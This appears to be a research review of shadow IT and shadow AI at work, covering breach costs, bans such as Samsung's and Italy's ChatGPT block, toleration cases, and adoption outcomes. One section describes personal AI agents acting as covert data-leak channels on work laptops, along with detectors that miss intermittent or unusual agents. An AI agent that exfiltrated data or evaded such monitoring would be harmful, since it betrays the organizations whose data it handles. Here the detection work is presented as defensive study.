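Unapproved tools can be especially valuable in hospitals, where saving a few minutes may matter to a patient. Baillette, Barlette and Berthevas reviewed 220 articles for *Benefits and Risks of Shadow IT in Health Care* and concluded that such tools help staff work more efficiently but also give attackers more ways in. Their sources include studies of surgeons and emergency doctors consulting each other over WhatsApp.

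Suppose a doctor photographs a wound and sends the picture to a specialist through a messaging app the hospital hasn't approved. The patient may get the right treatment sooner. But the picture may also stay on both doctors' private phones and in their online backups, where the hospital can't delete it. If it leaks, nobody can make the patient's diagnosis secret again.

Health care also had the most expensive breaches in IBM's 2025 study, at an average of $7.42 million, and they took the longest to identify and contain, at 279 days. The exact amount is uncertain because health care made up only 2% of the sample, or about 12 organizations. The ranking is more reliable, since health care had been the costliest industry in every edition for 14 years. It ranked first again in 2026, according to eSecurity Planet's *IBM 2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report* (2026).

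These averages cover only the organization's costs. They leave out the harm a leak does to patients, such as the distress when an employer or relative learns about an illness.

### Who gains and who pays

An employee who uses an unapproved tool benefits immediately, while the organization bears most of the cost of a rare disaster. In the earlier example of a 12-week wait for approval, the tool saved the employee 34 hours after set-up, which is worth $1,700 if an hour is worth $50. The organization shares in that gain if the employee spends the saved time on other work.

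The average breach in the 2025 study cost $4.44 million, so the tool is worthwhile for the organization only if its chance of causing such a breach is below about 1 in 2,600. At the average cost of a health care breach, the chance would have to be below about 1 in 4,400.

Suppose 1,000 employees each use such a tool, for a total gain of $1.7 million. If each of them has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a breach of average cost, the organization's expected loss is $444,000, which is less than the gain. If the chance is 1 in 1,000, the expected loss is $4.44 million, more than twice the gain.

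The employees could hardly tell these two situations apart. In either case, at least 999 out of 1,000 would probably see no breach from their own use and could reasonably conclude that the tool was safe. The organization can't estimate the true risk from IBM's figures either, because they cover what breaches cost, not how often a given tool causes one.

Losses can also be much larger than the average. IBM excluded very large breaches from its calculation, and the largest breach it included in the 2025 study involved 113,620 records. A single unapproved copy of a national customer database could expose far more records than that.

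Breaches can also harm customers, who had no say in which tools employees used. A breach can expose their data, and in the 2025 study, 45% of breached organizations said the breach had led them to raise their prices.

Employees who use unapproved tools can also lose by it. In the experiment by Allen, Burton, Smith and Wood, they had a lower chance of a bonus, which gives employees a reason to hide a tool even when it works well.

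Experiments on AI use suggest that people respond to such penalties in this way. *Shadow AI thrives under punitive social evaluation* reports three studies with 1,678 people applying for a small paid job and 477 people evaluating them. When applicants had to disclose AI use, visible use fell substantially, but some applicants used AI in ways that avoided detection. An employer that relies on disclosure would underestimate how much its staff use AI and miss both productive and risky uses.

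## What happened when organizations banned tools

Few researchers have measured tool use before and after a ban, so the evidence comes from the experience of individual companies, a national block on ChatGPT, and experiments and surveys on rules.

### The case for a ban

Some data must never leave an organization, and a company usually can't reverse a leak. Samsung Electronics gave this reason when it restricted chatbots in 2023. According to The Japan Times (2023), the company told staff in a memo that AI services store data on external servers, where it is hard to retrieve or delete, and that other users might see it.

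Sometimes sending data to a tool causes harm regardless of what happens to the data afterwards. *Governing Bring Your Own AI* (Bello and Hastings, 2026) describes a US case in which a defendant named Heppner entered case-strategy material into a consumer AI assistant. A court ruled that attorney-client privilege did not protect the material. Hospitals face a similar problem because providers of consumer chatbots generally don't sign the contract that US health privacy law requires for handling patient records.

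A complete ban is also easier to follow than a partial one, because a rule like "don't enter confidential data" requires employees to classify every text they paste, often in a hurry. *Samsung threatens to fire employees if they leak data to A.I. chatbots* (Gordon, 2023) describes two of the uploads that worried the company. One employee included confidential source code when asking ChatGPT to help fix a faulty database, and another shared an entire meeting to have it write the minutes. Both tasks were routine, and the employees may not have thought about secrecy at all.

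A ban gives an organization time to assess a new tool or build its own. Samsung called its ban temporary and promised in-house tools for translation and for summarizing documents.

These arguments are strongest where one leak would be disastrous. They also depend on employees obeying the rule or the organization being able to enforce it.

### How a ban changes an employee's choice

In the inequality introduced earlier, an employee adopts an unapproved tool if *g* × *w* > *s* + *p* × *F*, that is, if the hours the tool saves during the wait for approval exceed the set-up time plus the expected penalty. A ban is supposed to raise the chance of a penalty, *p*, and its size, *F*, but it also lengthens the wait, *w*, because approval will never come.

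The tool in the earlier example takes 2 hours to set up and saves 3 hours a week, or 144 hours over a 48-week working year. Even if the employee were certain to receive the 80-hour penalty at the end of the year, set-up and penalty together would take only 82 hours. A certain penalty would have to equal 142 hours, or about three and a half working weeks, to cancel the gain. At a 5% chance of punishment, it would have to equal 2,840 hours, which is more than a year's work. Losing a job can be a penalty of that size, and Samsung threatened dismissal.

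Technical blocking reduces the benefit of using an unapproved tool rather than increasing the expected penalty. If the office network blocks a chatbot and the employee has to retype everything on a private phone, the tool might save half an hour a week instead of 3 hours. The yearly gain falls to 24 hours, which a 27.5% chance of the 80-hour penalty is enough to cancel. An approved substitute that saves 2.5 of the 3 hours has the same effect, because the unapproved tool then saves only half an hour more.

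Bans can also make employees less willing to report problems. Someone who has pasted a client's file into a banned chatbot has a reason to keep quiet, even though a quick report would give the company its best chance of limiting the damage. The experiments with job applicants described earlier suggest that some people respond to penalties by hiding their AI use.

Employees often hide their use of AI even without a ban. Canale and Soulis quote a survey by Gillespie and colleagues in which 61% of employees had avoided revealing that they used AI, and one by Microsoft and LinkedIn in which 52% of people who used AI at work were reluctant to admit using it for their most important tasks. Only 6% of employees in the first survey said their organization banned generative AI, so bans can't explain most of this secrecy, though they may add to it.

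Employees may also respond to a ban by switching tools. If a company forbids one chatbot by name, employees can use another that the company has never examined. The company then records less use of the forbidden chatbot and the ban appears to work, but employees are sending the same documents to a different provider.

### Experiments and surveys on penalties

In a randomized test from 2022, stricter penalties had no detectable effect on how likely finance executives said they were to install unapproved software. For *Shadow IT Behavior of Financial Executives in Germany and Italy*, Castellano, Felden and Pinsker asked 229 executives to imagine that a vendor had shown them an analytics tool that was faster than Excel. Company policy allowed only software approved by the IT department, which needed several weeks to buy and install the tool. The executives could do both themselves in half a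 day. They rated how likely they were to install it themselves from 0 (would not) to 10 (definitely would).

The executives then read one of two randomly assigned descriptions of the penalties. In the strict version, violators received warnings, and three warnings could lead to dismissal. In the lenient version, violators only had to meet with their department head. The executives rated the likelihood again, then read that other people's downloads of the tool had caused either many data breaches or none, and gave a final rating.

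| Time of the rating | German executives | Italian executives |
|---|---|---|
| After reading the scenario | 5.95 | 4.62 |
| After reading about the penalties | 4.46 | 3.45 |
| After reading about breaches | 5.14 | 3.29 |

The averages in the table combine the strict and lenient versions at each step. Executives who read the strict version were not significantly less willing to install the tool than those who read the lenient one (*p* = 0.26, so a difference this large would arise by chance about a quarter of the time if severity had no effect).

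Penalties may still have an effect. Average willingness fell by more than a point in both countries after the executives read about the penalties. But every executive read one version or the other, so being asked to reconsider could also explain the drop. Castellano and colleagues acknowledge that their strict version may have been too mild to provoke a response.

Executives who read that the tool had led to many breaches were less willing to install it than those who read that it had led to none (*p* < 0.001). The German average rose from 4.46 to 5.14 at this step, so reading that there had been no breaches probably made some executives more willing. The experiment shows that people respond to specific information about a tool's risk, but it does not show how much effect a warning has by itself.

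General security awareness did not have the same effect. German executives with high cybersecurity awareness were initially more willing to install the tool (6.55) than those with low awareness (5.33). Castellano and his co-authors attribute this to a self-service business culture in which capable people expect to solve their own IT problems.

The deterrence study by Vance and colleagues covered more countries but only one company. They surveyed 615 employees of a multinational in 48 countries. Each employee read one of six stories about a colleague breaking a security rule, for example by carrying data on an unencrypted portable drive, and estimated how likely they were to do the same. The researchers then calculated how strongly each factor predicted that intention when they held the others constant:

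| Factor | Coefficient |
|---|---|
| Belief that the act is morally wrong | −0.47 |
| Acceptance of neutralizations | 0.20 |
| Shame | −0.12 |
| Formal and informal penalties | 0.01 and 0.07, neither significant |

A negative number means that the factor goes with a lower intention to break the rule. The expected disapproval of others did matter to employees with strongly collectivist values. For some respondents, chosen at random, the story also mentioned that the colleague knew the act broke company policy. This made no significant difference, which suggests that stating a rule clearly may not be enough.

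The study is limited as evidence on bans because none of the six stories was about installing unapproved software, and the researchers measured how severe and likely employees thought punishment would be without changing the punishment. Penalties helped predict intentions before the researchers added neutralization and moral belief to the analysis. If punishing an act gradually convinces employees that it is wrong, the final coefficients understate the influence of penalties.

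Both studies measured stated intentions. Klesel, Weber and colleagues (2019), in *Are Employees Following the Rules?*, instead used employees' own reports of what they did. They interviewed staff of German local administrations by telephone. The 381 people who gave usable answers about the rules on private devices also rated, on a seven-point scale, the statement that they used such devices for work.

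| Policy the employee reported | Employees | Average use of private devices |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | 138 | 1.91 |
| No rule | 172 | 2.26 |
| Allowed | 71 | 3.21 |

Employees used private devices significantly more where the employer allowed them. The difference between a prohibition and no rule was not significant, and Klesel and colleagues suggest that this is because use was low to begin with. Average use without a rule was already close to the bottom of the scale, so a prohibition could not reduce it much.

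The survey is also consistent with a useful effect. A rough calculation from the published averages and spreads gives a 95% range of about zero to 0.7 points for the difference between no rule and a prohibition. At the upper end, prohibition would remove more than half of the use above the scale's minimum. It is also possible that existing use influenced the rules, since administrations may allow personal phones because their staff already rely on them.

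### Italy's block on ChatGPT

On April 1, 2023, Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT over privacy concerns. Access returned in late April, after its developer, OpenAI, responded to those concerns. Because the block was sudden and nationwide, researchers could compare Italian software developers with developers elsewhere, using public records from GitHub, a code-sharing website.

Kreitmeir and Raschky (2024), in *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI*, analyzed over 36,000 GitHub users in Italy, Austria, France and Spain. They compared the four working days before and after Italy's ChatGPT block began and found no significant overall change in the quantity or quality of Italian users' output, although these users resolved fewer issues (reported bugs and requests). Less experienced Italian users, defined as those with accounts created in 2017 or later, were about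 10% more likely to record any output during the first two business days of the block, and project owners accepted a larger share of their proposed changes.

A longer study, *Beyond Code* (Bonabi, Bana and colleagues, 2025), reached a different conclusion. It followed 88,022 users in Italy, France and Portugal from eight weeks before Italy's four-week ChatGPT block until four weeks after it. Losing ChatGPT reduced developers' productivity by 6.4% and their use of new programming languages by 8.4%. When access returned, activities such as reviewing other people's code increased by 9.6%. Less experienced developers gained the most productivity from access, the opposite of what Kreitmeir and Raschky found.

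Bonabi and colleagues attribute the disagreement mainly to timing. Developers design, write, test and revise software over weeks, so a four-day window can miss a slowdown. The two teams also measured output differently. In their main analysis, Kreitmeir and Raschky recorded whether a user did anything productive on a given day, which doesn't distinguish one contribution from ten. The longer study is more relevant to a company considering a permanent ban, although other differences between the countries had more time to affect its results.

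The 6.4% is also an average over all developers in the sample, including those who never used ChatGPT. If, for example, a third of them had used it and the others were unaffected, the loss per user would have been about 19%. Italian developers also still had alternatives, because the block didn't affect GitHub Copilot, an AI tool for completing code, or the chatbots Claude and Bard. The estimates therefore measure the effect of losing one product, not all AI tools. Coding tools have improved so much since April 2023 that losing all of them would almost certainly hurt developers far more today.

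Many Italians tried to keep using ChatGPT. Kreitmeir and Raschky measured interest in tools that get around network blocks in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023), an earlier version of their paper. On the first working day after the ban, Google searches for virtual private networks (VPNs) rose by 52 points on an index from 0 to 100, and over the week they averaged about 21 points above the expected level. The number of people using one type of connection to Tor, an anonymity network, rose by a little under 10%, but ordinary Tor connections did not change significantly.

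These figures cover all Italian internet users, so they don't show what employees did at work. The 52 points are a change in relative search interest, not the share of the population that looked for a VPN. In the 2024 version, Kreitmeir and Raschky note that many organizations prohibit such tools on work devices, which may have confined their use mainly to private devices and home networks.

The 2023 version also reported that, among users who listed an employer or other organization, the likelihood of releasing a new version of a program fell by about 50% in the first two business days and then recovered. This is poor evidence of how much harm a ban does, because the estimate came from about 8,000 users, releases are rare, and the 2024 version that replaced the paper did not repeat it.

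### Samsung's ban and reversal

Samsung, the best-known company to have banned chatbots, did so after engineers leaked confidential data through a tool it had approved, so the leaks did not involve shadow AI. KED Global's *Spooked by data leak, Samsung bans use of ChatGPT, other AI tools* reports that the company had allowed its engineers to use ChatGPT to help fix source code. Bello and Hastings report that within about twenty days, three engineers entered semiconductor source code, defect-detection algorithms and the transcript of a confidential meeting.

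Samsung announced a ban on generative AI tools to one of its largest divisions on May 1, 2023. The division that includes the chip business sharply restricted the tools but did not ban them completely. In a company survey the month before, 65% of respondents had said that such tools posed a security risk, which was also management's concern.

For the next three years, the company restricted outside AI services and encouraged staff to use Gauss, its in-house AI. It then piloted outside services with 2,500 employees, according to Herald Business' *DX division to launch ChatGPT, Gemini Enterprise and Claude on Friday*. On June 12, 2026, the division that makes phones and appliances began to allow ChatGPT, Gemini Enterprise and Claude, while the chip division had not yet set a date for doing so (The Korea Times' *Samsung Electronics to introduce ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude in operations* (2026)).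 Nine days later, OpenAI's *Samsung Electronics brings ChatGPT and Codex to employees* (2026) announced a wider agreement covering all Samsung Electronics employees in Korea and everyone in the phone and appliance division worldwide.

Samsung's reversal doesn't prove that its ban was a mistake. A ban that lasts until a safer product exists has done what its defenders promise. In 2023, OpenAI could train its models on what people typed into ChatGPT. The version Samsung adopted in 2026 has data protection, user management and security controls for companies.

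But three years is a long time to wait, and the in-house substitute evidently did not satisfy the company. The Korea Times reports that Samsung wanted to stop relying solely on its own AI and give employees more choice. It is not known how many employees used outside chatbots during the ban, or how much work employees lost by going without them, so Samsung's experience can't show whether bans work.

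In 2026, an employee of a US community bank used a personal account and device to upload customers' names, Social Security numbers and dates of birth to an AI application, according to Bello and Hastings. The bank considered the event serious enough to report to the US securities regulator. It then blocked unapproved AI websites and tightened access to its data. Tightening access may matter more, because a filter on the bank's network can't stop an upload from a personal phone on a mobile connection.

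### Personal AI agents

The case for a ban is stronger for personal AI agents than for chatbots. An employee has to choose what to paste into a chatbot, while an agent on a work laptop can open files and run commands by itself. Canale and Soulis quote a January 2026 warning from Cisco security researchers, prompted by a personal agent called OpenClaw. The researchers wrote that such agents "can become covert data-leak channels" that traditional data protection software does not catch.

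A ban on AI agents is harder to enforce than a ban on chatbots. Blocking a chatbot's website stops most use on an office network, whereas an agent may be a short script that never appears on a list of installed programs. A company can look for typical agent behavior, such as contacting a remote service and then running commands, but ordinary programming tools do the same. Canale and Soulis tested two such detection rules and found that both also flagged every ordinary program built to behave like an agent. A company that blocked everything the rules flagged would interrupt its developers' legitimate work.

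Canale and Soulis built a detector that also checks which remote service a program contacts. They tested it on one computer with 12 artificial agents. The detector found each agent in most runs and flagged none of the look-alikes. When an agent worked only intermittently, about one scan in three detected it. Hourly scans over an eight-hour day would have about a 96% chance of detecting such an agent at least once, if the results of the scans were independent. The detector missed some other kinds of agents entirely.

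These results suggest that a company can detect many forbidden agents but can't assume it has found them all. Determining whether a ban reduces their number would require counts from real workplaces before and after the rule. Canale and Soulis list a field study of how common such agents are as future work. Their own detector shows employees a notice they have to acknowledge, which prevents them from claiming later that they didn't know the rule, but it doesn't block anything.

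### A model that gives written bans no credit

Canale and Soulis also argue that prohibition alone does not solve the problem. They quote a result from Bello and Hastings's model, in which organizations that rely on prohibition end up with about as much risk as the baseline. That result follows from the model's definitions, so it is not evidence that bans fail.

Bello and Hastings rank organizations on five levels, from "prohibition" to "optimized". For each level they count how many of seven types of technical control are active, such as web filters and software that inspects outgoing data. If *T* is the active share of the seven, the remaining gap in protection is

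gap = 0.77 × (1 − 0.9 × *T*)

The prohibition level is defined as a written ban with no technical controls, so *T* is 0 and the gap is 0.77. This level is also the baseline, so the ban matches it by definition.

The gap of 0.77 also depends largely on an assumption. Bello and Hastings assume that an organization can enforce only a quarter of the protection in existing AI guidelines when employees use personal accounts. The gap would be 0.86 if that share were 15% and 0.63 if it were 40%, but the written ban equals the baseline across that range.

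The model's overall score, which runs from 1 to 5, reveals another assumption:

score = 1 + 4 × (0.4 × *R* + 0.3 × *C* + 0.3 × *T*)

*R* is the reduction in risk and *C* is 1 minus the gap. The prohibition level scores about 1.3, which matches the 1.28 that the formula gives when *T* and *R* are both 0 and *C* is 0.23. The score therefore rests on the assumption that a written ban prevents no leaks. A real ban that persuaded half the staff to stop using chatbots would get the same score.

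The model also doesn't distinguish between forbidding a tool and allowing it. A company that bans chatbots and enforces the ban with a web filter has one of the seven controls, which reduces the gap to about 0.67. A company that permits chatbots but filters other websites gets the same result.

Bello and Hastings explain that bans leave risk near the baseline because bans don't address why employees use personal AI tools. This is plausible and fits the interviews and surveys described earlier, but their calculation can't support it because they deliberately left out human behavior. They also state that the model is not empirical. The model works as an argument against relying on a written rule alone.

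### When a ban works

A ban prevents some breaches, but it also takes a useful tool away from employees who obey and may drive the others into hiding. Whether it is worthwhile depends on how many people it stops. Suppose that

- a tool is worth *b* to the organization for each person who uses it,
- each user has a chance *q* of causing a breach that costs *H*,
- a ban stops a share *r* of users, and
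- the rest hide their use, which raises their risk by a share *c*.

The ban is worthwhile if

*r* × (*qH* − *b*) > (1 − *r*) × *c* × *qH*

With the figures used earlier, *b* is $1,700 and *H* is $4.44 million. If the chance of a breach is 1 in 1,000, the expected damage *qH* is $4,440 per user. If we guess that hiding raises the risk by half, the ban has to stop about 45% of users for its benefit to outweigh the extra risk from hidden use.

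The first condition for a successful ban is a serious hazard. At a breach risk of 1 in 10,000, the expected damage is only $444 per user, which is less than the tool is worth, so a ban would lose money even if everyone obeyed it. A drawing program that never touches confidential files usually doesn't justify a ban, but patient records, trade secrets and legal strategy can, because the damage from exposing them is exceptionally large and permanent.

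The ban also needs technical enforcement, so that it stops a larger share of people. The best example is the Australian infrastructure operator mentioned earlier, which blocked unapproved AI tools early and, unlike the other 26 organizations, did not describe shadow AI as common. One organization is weak evidence, and its leaders may have overlooked hidden use. Still, the result fits the inequality for the employee's choice, in which blocking reduces what the tool is worth even if nobody is caught. The bank's case suggests that enforcement should limit who can copy sensitive data as well as which websites they can open.

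An approved substitute reduces what the organization loses by banning the outside tool and makes employees more willing to obey. If the substitute provides $1,200 of the $1,700 in value, the ban has to stop only 36% of users instead of 45%. The substitute has to be available when the ban begins, since employees who spend months without one have time to form new habits.

A ban should be narrow. A hospital could forbid staff to enter patient records into consumer chatbots, block those chatbots on the computers that hold the records, and provide a tool whose vendor has signed the required contract. Staff could still use other chatbots on other computers for tasks such as drafting a parking notice. Banning all AI would prevent few additional leaks of patient data and would give far more employees a reason to break the rule.

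## What happened when organizations looked away

An organization can tolerate unapproved tools by having no rule about them, or by having one that managers ignore or even break. Without a rule, a nurse who wants to send a colleague a patient's photo has to guess whether that is acceptable. If a firm forbids texting clients but a trader's boss does it every day, the trader knows the rule and has good reason to think nobody will enforce it.

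### The case for toleration

Ignoring unapproved tools takes no work at first. Someone has to write, explain and enforce a ban, and formal approval takes up the IT department's time, often for tools that people soon abandon. Suppose ten teams each try a new tool, a review takes 40 hours, and seven of the teams lose interest within three months. Reviewing all ten tools at the start would take 400 hours, while reviewing only the three still in use after that would take 120 and let reviewers see what people use them for.

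Toleration also keeps useful tools running, so the organization doesn't lose the hours they save while employees wait for approval.

The strongest argument for looking away is that an organization can learn what its employees need. People who don't expect punishment have less reason to hide a tool, and a tool that spreads through a department suggests that the official software lacks something. But the organization learns this only if somebody pays attention. In the ten-team example, the IT department can't review the three surviving tools unless it knows they exist.

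### Two universities compared

Lüker, Winkler and Kude (2016) compared toleration with a middle course at two universities in *IT Consumerization and Compliant Use*. They interviewed 36 people: 15 researchers at each university's business school, plus six managers and IT officials. Both universities officially had the same rule, to use work devices for work and private devices for private purposes.

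The laissez-faire university did not publicize or enforce this rule. It had no central policy on buying devices either, so staff negotiated purchases from their department's research budget. A manager in its IT department said of using private phones for work, "We do not recommend it", but added that the IT department would support them if absolutely necessary.

The university that took a middle course published its rules on its intranet. It also gave each researcher an account for work expenses, which they could use to buy phones and tablets from a catalog of approved models. Anyone who needed something else could apply for an exception.

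| Measure | Laissez-faire | Middle course |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding of the rule on using devices (1 to 5) | 3.87 | 4.67 |
| Satisfaction with the rule on buying devices (1 to 5) | 4.20 | 3.13 |
| Work devices: share of calls that were for work | 97% | 68% |
| Work devices: share of document use that was for work | 85% | 55% |
| Work devices: share of email that was for work | 85% | 88% |
| Private devices: share of calls that were private | 80% | 85% |
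| Private devices: share of document use that was private | 50% | 57% |
| Private devices: share of email that was private | 31% | 27% |

Only the differences in the first four rows were statistically significant. Researchers under the middle course understood the policy better but liked it less. Lüker and colleagues call this a paradox, though it is less puzzling given that the two questions concerned different rules. The middle-course university had openly explained its rule on using devices. For buying them, it had a catalog that some researchers found too narrow and a process they found bureaucratic. A purchasing manager there said that reaching an agreement with a supplier took around six months. Staff at the laissez-faire university could choose any phone they liked, although those with smartphones had all paid for them privately.

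The laissez-faire university also appears to have had better compliance on work devices. Respect for the rule probably explains little of this, since most of its work devices were landline phones, which are less tempting for private use than the smartphones and tablets at the other university. The 85% figure for document use is based on only two devices.

The figures for private devices are more relevant to shadow IT, and they barely differ. At both universities, about 70% of the email use on private devices was for work, which the rule forbade. Publishing the rule and subsidizing approved devices did not visibly reduce this. One researcher under the middle course preferred to do everything on a private phone because "I don't want people to investigate". Stricter rules on work phones gave that person a reason to move work onto a phone the university couldn't see.

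The comparison is too small to show whether toleration is better or worse than a middle course. The laissez-faire group was also about ten years younger on average and consisted mostly of doctoral students, so age or job could explain some of the differences.

### Personal messaging on Wall Street

US securities rules require brokers to keep records of business communications so that regulators can examine them. Between December 2021 and January 2025, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) penalized financial firms whose staff had discussed business on personal phones.

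The series began with JPMorgan's brokerage subsidiary, which admitted the facts and paid $125 million. According to the SEC's *JPMorgan Admits to Widespread Recordkeeping Failures and Agrees to Pay $125 Million* (2021), employees often discussed securities business by text message, WhatsApp and personal email from at least January 2018 to November 2020, and the firm preserved none of these messages. The practice was firm-wide and "not hidden within the firm". Managing directors and other senior supervisors, who were responsible for enforcing the firm's policies, also used these channels.

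In September 2022, the SEC (2022) announced penalties of more than $1.1 billion against 16 firms, including Goldman Sachs, Morgan Stanley and Citigroup. Supervisors and senior executives had again taken part in the off-channel communications. The last group, 12 firms, agreed to pay a combined $63 million in January 2025, according to White & Case's *SEC Announces Possible Last Wave of Off-Channel Communications Enforcement Actions*. The SEC (2026) counts 95 actions and $2.3 billion in penalties overall. Some actions covered a firm and its affiliates, so 95 is not an exact count of firms.

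In 2021, the SEC said that JPMorgan's missing messages had deprived investigators of evidence, in some instances permanently. In April 2026, under new leadership, it said that the cases had identified no direct harm to investors and had been a misuse of its resources. Both statements can be true, because investigators can't check messages that nobody kept for evidence that investors were cheated.

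Enforcement has since weakened, but the rules have not changed. In March 2026, the lawyers Choe and Patrone (2026) wrote in *Litigated Off-Channel Communications Charge Survives Motion to Dismiss* that the SEC had brought no similar actions since January 2025. The same month, SEC commissioner Mark Uyeda told a conference that cases about messaging alone were no longer a priority (Nicodemus, 2026, Compliance Week).

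Firms that go back to looking away would still be taking a risk. In February 2026, a federal judge refused to dismiss a record-keeping charge against Arete Wealth Management, a brokerage whose representatives had texted clients though they knew the firm forbade it. Arete argued that the practice was industry-wide, which pointed to unclear standards rather than misconduct. The judge answered that misconduct is not necessarily excused "simply because it recurs". In January, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the brokerage industry's own regulator, had fined another firm $750,000 over such messages. As recently as December, the lawyer Carrie Wingfield warned brokers in *FINRA Enforcement in the SEC's "Back to Basics" Era* (2026) not to mistake the SEC's new course for a change in what regulators care about.

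The penalties seem to have changed how firms behave. Experts interviewed by Jarvis (2025) in *SEC Off-Channel Sweep Led To Recordkeeping Compliance* said the penalties had boosted firms' efforts to keep records. But more effort doesn't necessarily mean fewer private messages, and the SEC's figures don't measure those.

### WhatsApp in a Scottish health board

NHS Lanarkshire, a health board in Scotland, came to tolerate WhatsApp after allowing it as an emergency measure. On March 11, 2020, at the start of the pandemic, the board's crisis-management group decided to make the app available on work phones so that it could set up its own group chat. The group considered WhatsApp essential and understood that people would share only basic information. But the board did not assess the risk to patient data and had no policy on WhatsApp.

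Thirteen days later, a team that looked after patients created its own WhatsApp group. Its members were spending less time in the office, and the chat replaced the conversations they used to have there. According to the *NHS Lanarkshire Reprimand* from the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), Britain's data protection regulator, 26 staff had access to the group over about two years, and they made at least 533 entries containing patients' names. At least 215 of these included phone numbers, 96 dates of birth and 28 addresses. The staff also shared 15 images, three videos and four screenshots.

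Someone also mistakenly added a person who did not work for the board to the group, according to the BBC's *Health board staff shared patient data on WhatsApp*. While that person was in the group, the chat revealed the names and addresses of two children, among other details. Nobody reported the mistake to the line manager or anyone else responsible. Employees may therefore keep quiet about an error even when no clear rule gives them a reason to fear reporting it.

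The board's policies did not clearly mention messaging apps, and some staff who asked their managers about WhatsApp got unclear answers. Staff also assumed the group was acceptable because it included a particular person, whose role the ICO blacked out in the published document. Some thought the app was secure because it advertised encryption.

The board also had no secure system for transferring clinical images, and staff were not supposed to take or share them. Some parents sent photographs anyway, because family doctors had asked them for pictures in the past.

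The ICO (2023) announced its reprimand, a formal criticism without a fine, on August 1, 2023. It listed measures that would probably have made the problem less likely, including assessing the app's risks before offering it to staff and telling them at that point what they could use it for. It also recommended that the board consider a secure system for images, which would meet the staff's need as well as address the violation.

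### How toleration fails over time

A tolerated tool tends to spread because each person who uses it makes the next more comfortable doing the same. A manager's example probably has more influence than a colleague's, because the manager is the person who would have to object. Neither official case shows how fast this happens, because investigators arrived after the practice was established and did not trace how it spread from person to person.

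As more people use the tool, their work comes to depend on it. Suppose five people start keeping project notes in an unapproved app, the number of users doubles every six months, and each user adds 20 notes a month that exist nowhere else. If moving a note to an official system takes a minute and training a user takes two hours, the cost of leaving the app grows quickly:

| Time since the first use | Users to train | Notes to move | Total work |
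|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 10 | 600 | 30 hours |
| 2 years | 80 | 9,000 | 310 hours |

These numbers are invented, and real growth slows once most of the team has joined. But they show why tolerating a tool can seem easy for a long time. The organization does no migration work while it looks away, but the hours needed to stop using the tool rise every month. A 310-hour migration also gives managers a strong reason to postpone the decision.

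Records kept in unapproved tools can disappear at any point. When NHS Lanarkshire finally acted, it told staff not to share personal data on WhatsApp, then seized and reset the phones of those involved, which deleted the chat. The images and videos had never been in any clinical system, so a clinician could not have found an old photograph there to compare with a patient's later condition. The board had also lost other WhatsApp conversations before it could give the ICO details of them, because it had reassigned the phone numbers.

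By this stage, a ban is likely to look arbitrary to the people it affects. The Lanarkshire staff lost their phones over a practice their managers had failed to rule out when asked. An employee who has watched supervisors break a rule for three years can reasonably ask why it matters now, and can easily use that question to justify carrying on in secret.

Financial firms made a similar complaint about the SEC. Commissioners Hester Peirce and Mark Uyeda objected in 2024 that the rules did not make clear which messages they covered. Morgan Lewis' *The SEC's Recent Off-Channel Communications Settlements Create More Uncertainty* (2024) quotes their argument that "effective deterrence requires persons to understand what conduct is prohibited." The penalties also varied widely. In 2024, the SEC imposed no penalty on the investment bank Qatalyst, which had reported itself, cooperated and made substantial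 efforts to comply. According to the law firm Holland & Knight (2025), several firms that had settled early asked for the better terms that later firms received, and the SEC refused.

Leniency toward a firm that reports itself encourages others to come forward, but better terms for firms that happen to settle later are harder to defend. An employer that wants to stop tolerating unapproved tools can avoid the same problem by announcing a date, holding managers to the rule from that day and not punishing people who disclose what they used before it.

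### Where toleration has done little harm

The two official cases probably make toleration look worse than it usually is, because regulators don't publish documents about tools that caused no trouble. Even in Lanarkshire, the known leak was small. Everyone in the group except the outsider was entitled to see the patients' data as part of their job, and the board was confident that the data had gone no further.

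The survey of German local administrations showed that the absence of a rule doesn't always lead to heavy use. The Australian infrastructure operators knew of no major incidents despite widespread shadow AI.

Tolerating a tool is safest when it holds no sensitive data, the organization has no duty to keep what people write in it, and the team could stop using it tomorrow. An app for planning the office lunch meets all three conditions. If the team starts keeping client contacts in the app, it then holds sensitive data, and someone should decide whether to allow it.

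## What happened when organizations adopted the tools

Once someone in charge learns of an unapproved tool, the IT department may take it over, leave it with the people who built it, or offer them an official substitute. Researchers have recorded fairly well which option organizations choose and why, but they have rarely checked whether the choice worked.

### How hidden tools come to light

Organizations often discover shadow IT by accident. In *Leaving the Shadow*, Fürstenau, Rothe and Sandner (2020) name three typical occasions: a reorganization, a major change to the company's IT, and a failure that the tool's users can't fix themselves. For example, a department may process its orders for years in a database it built itself, and tell the IT department about it only when it stops opening.

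An organization can also search for unapproved tools itself. Klotz and colleagues list several methods in their review, including scanning the software on employees' devices, reading help desk requests, surveying employees and assessing the company's IT architecture. Each method misses something. A scan finds an unapproved program, but it can't distinguish a spreadsheet that much of a department relies on from any other Excel file. Help desk requests reveal only the tools whose users are willing to ask for help, and surveys depend on honest answers.

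Employees may also voluntarily report the tools they use if the IT department offers to support them. Whether they benefit from reporting a tool depends on what the organization then does with it.

### What happened to 27 systems

Fürstenau and his co-authors investigated this in 35 interviews with 29 people, including people who had built or used shadow systems, IT managers and consultants. Most of the interviews took place between January 2015 and October 2016. Together, the interviewees described 27 systems at 17 organizations headquartered in Germany or Switzerland. The smallest organization had 100 employees and the largest more than 100,000.

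After discovering a shadow IT system, an organization has to decide whether to keep it. If it discontinues the system, it can replace it or do without one. If it keeps the system, either the IT department takes charge or the business unit stays in charge.

| Outcome | Systems |
|---|---|
| Discontinued without a replacement | 4 |
| Discontinued and replaced | 11 |
| Kept, with the IT department in charge | 4 |
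| Kept, with the business unit in charge | 8 |

More than half of the systems did not survive in their original form. But replacing a system with an official one is also a kind of formal adoption, so as many as 23 of the 27 cases ended in adoption.

Researchers have paid little attention to the most common outcome. Of the 107 publications that Klotz and colleagues reviewed, 3% discussed shutting down a known system and 21% discussed sharing responsibility for one.

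To explain the outcomes, Fürstenau and colleagues classified each system on six points. One was technical deficiencies, such as an outdated platform or a poor connection to other systems. Another was social deficiencies, which concern people or tasks, such as dependence on one employee, a failing vendor or faulty business logic. The other four were how widely people used the system, how important its task was, how strict the organization's IT policies were, and whether the business unit and the IT department trusted each other.

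The researchers then looked for combinations that occurred at least twice with the same outcome. They found six, which cover 22 of the 27 systems.

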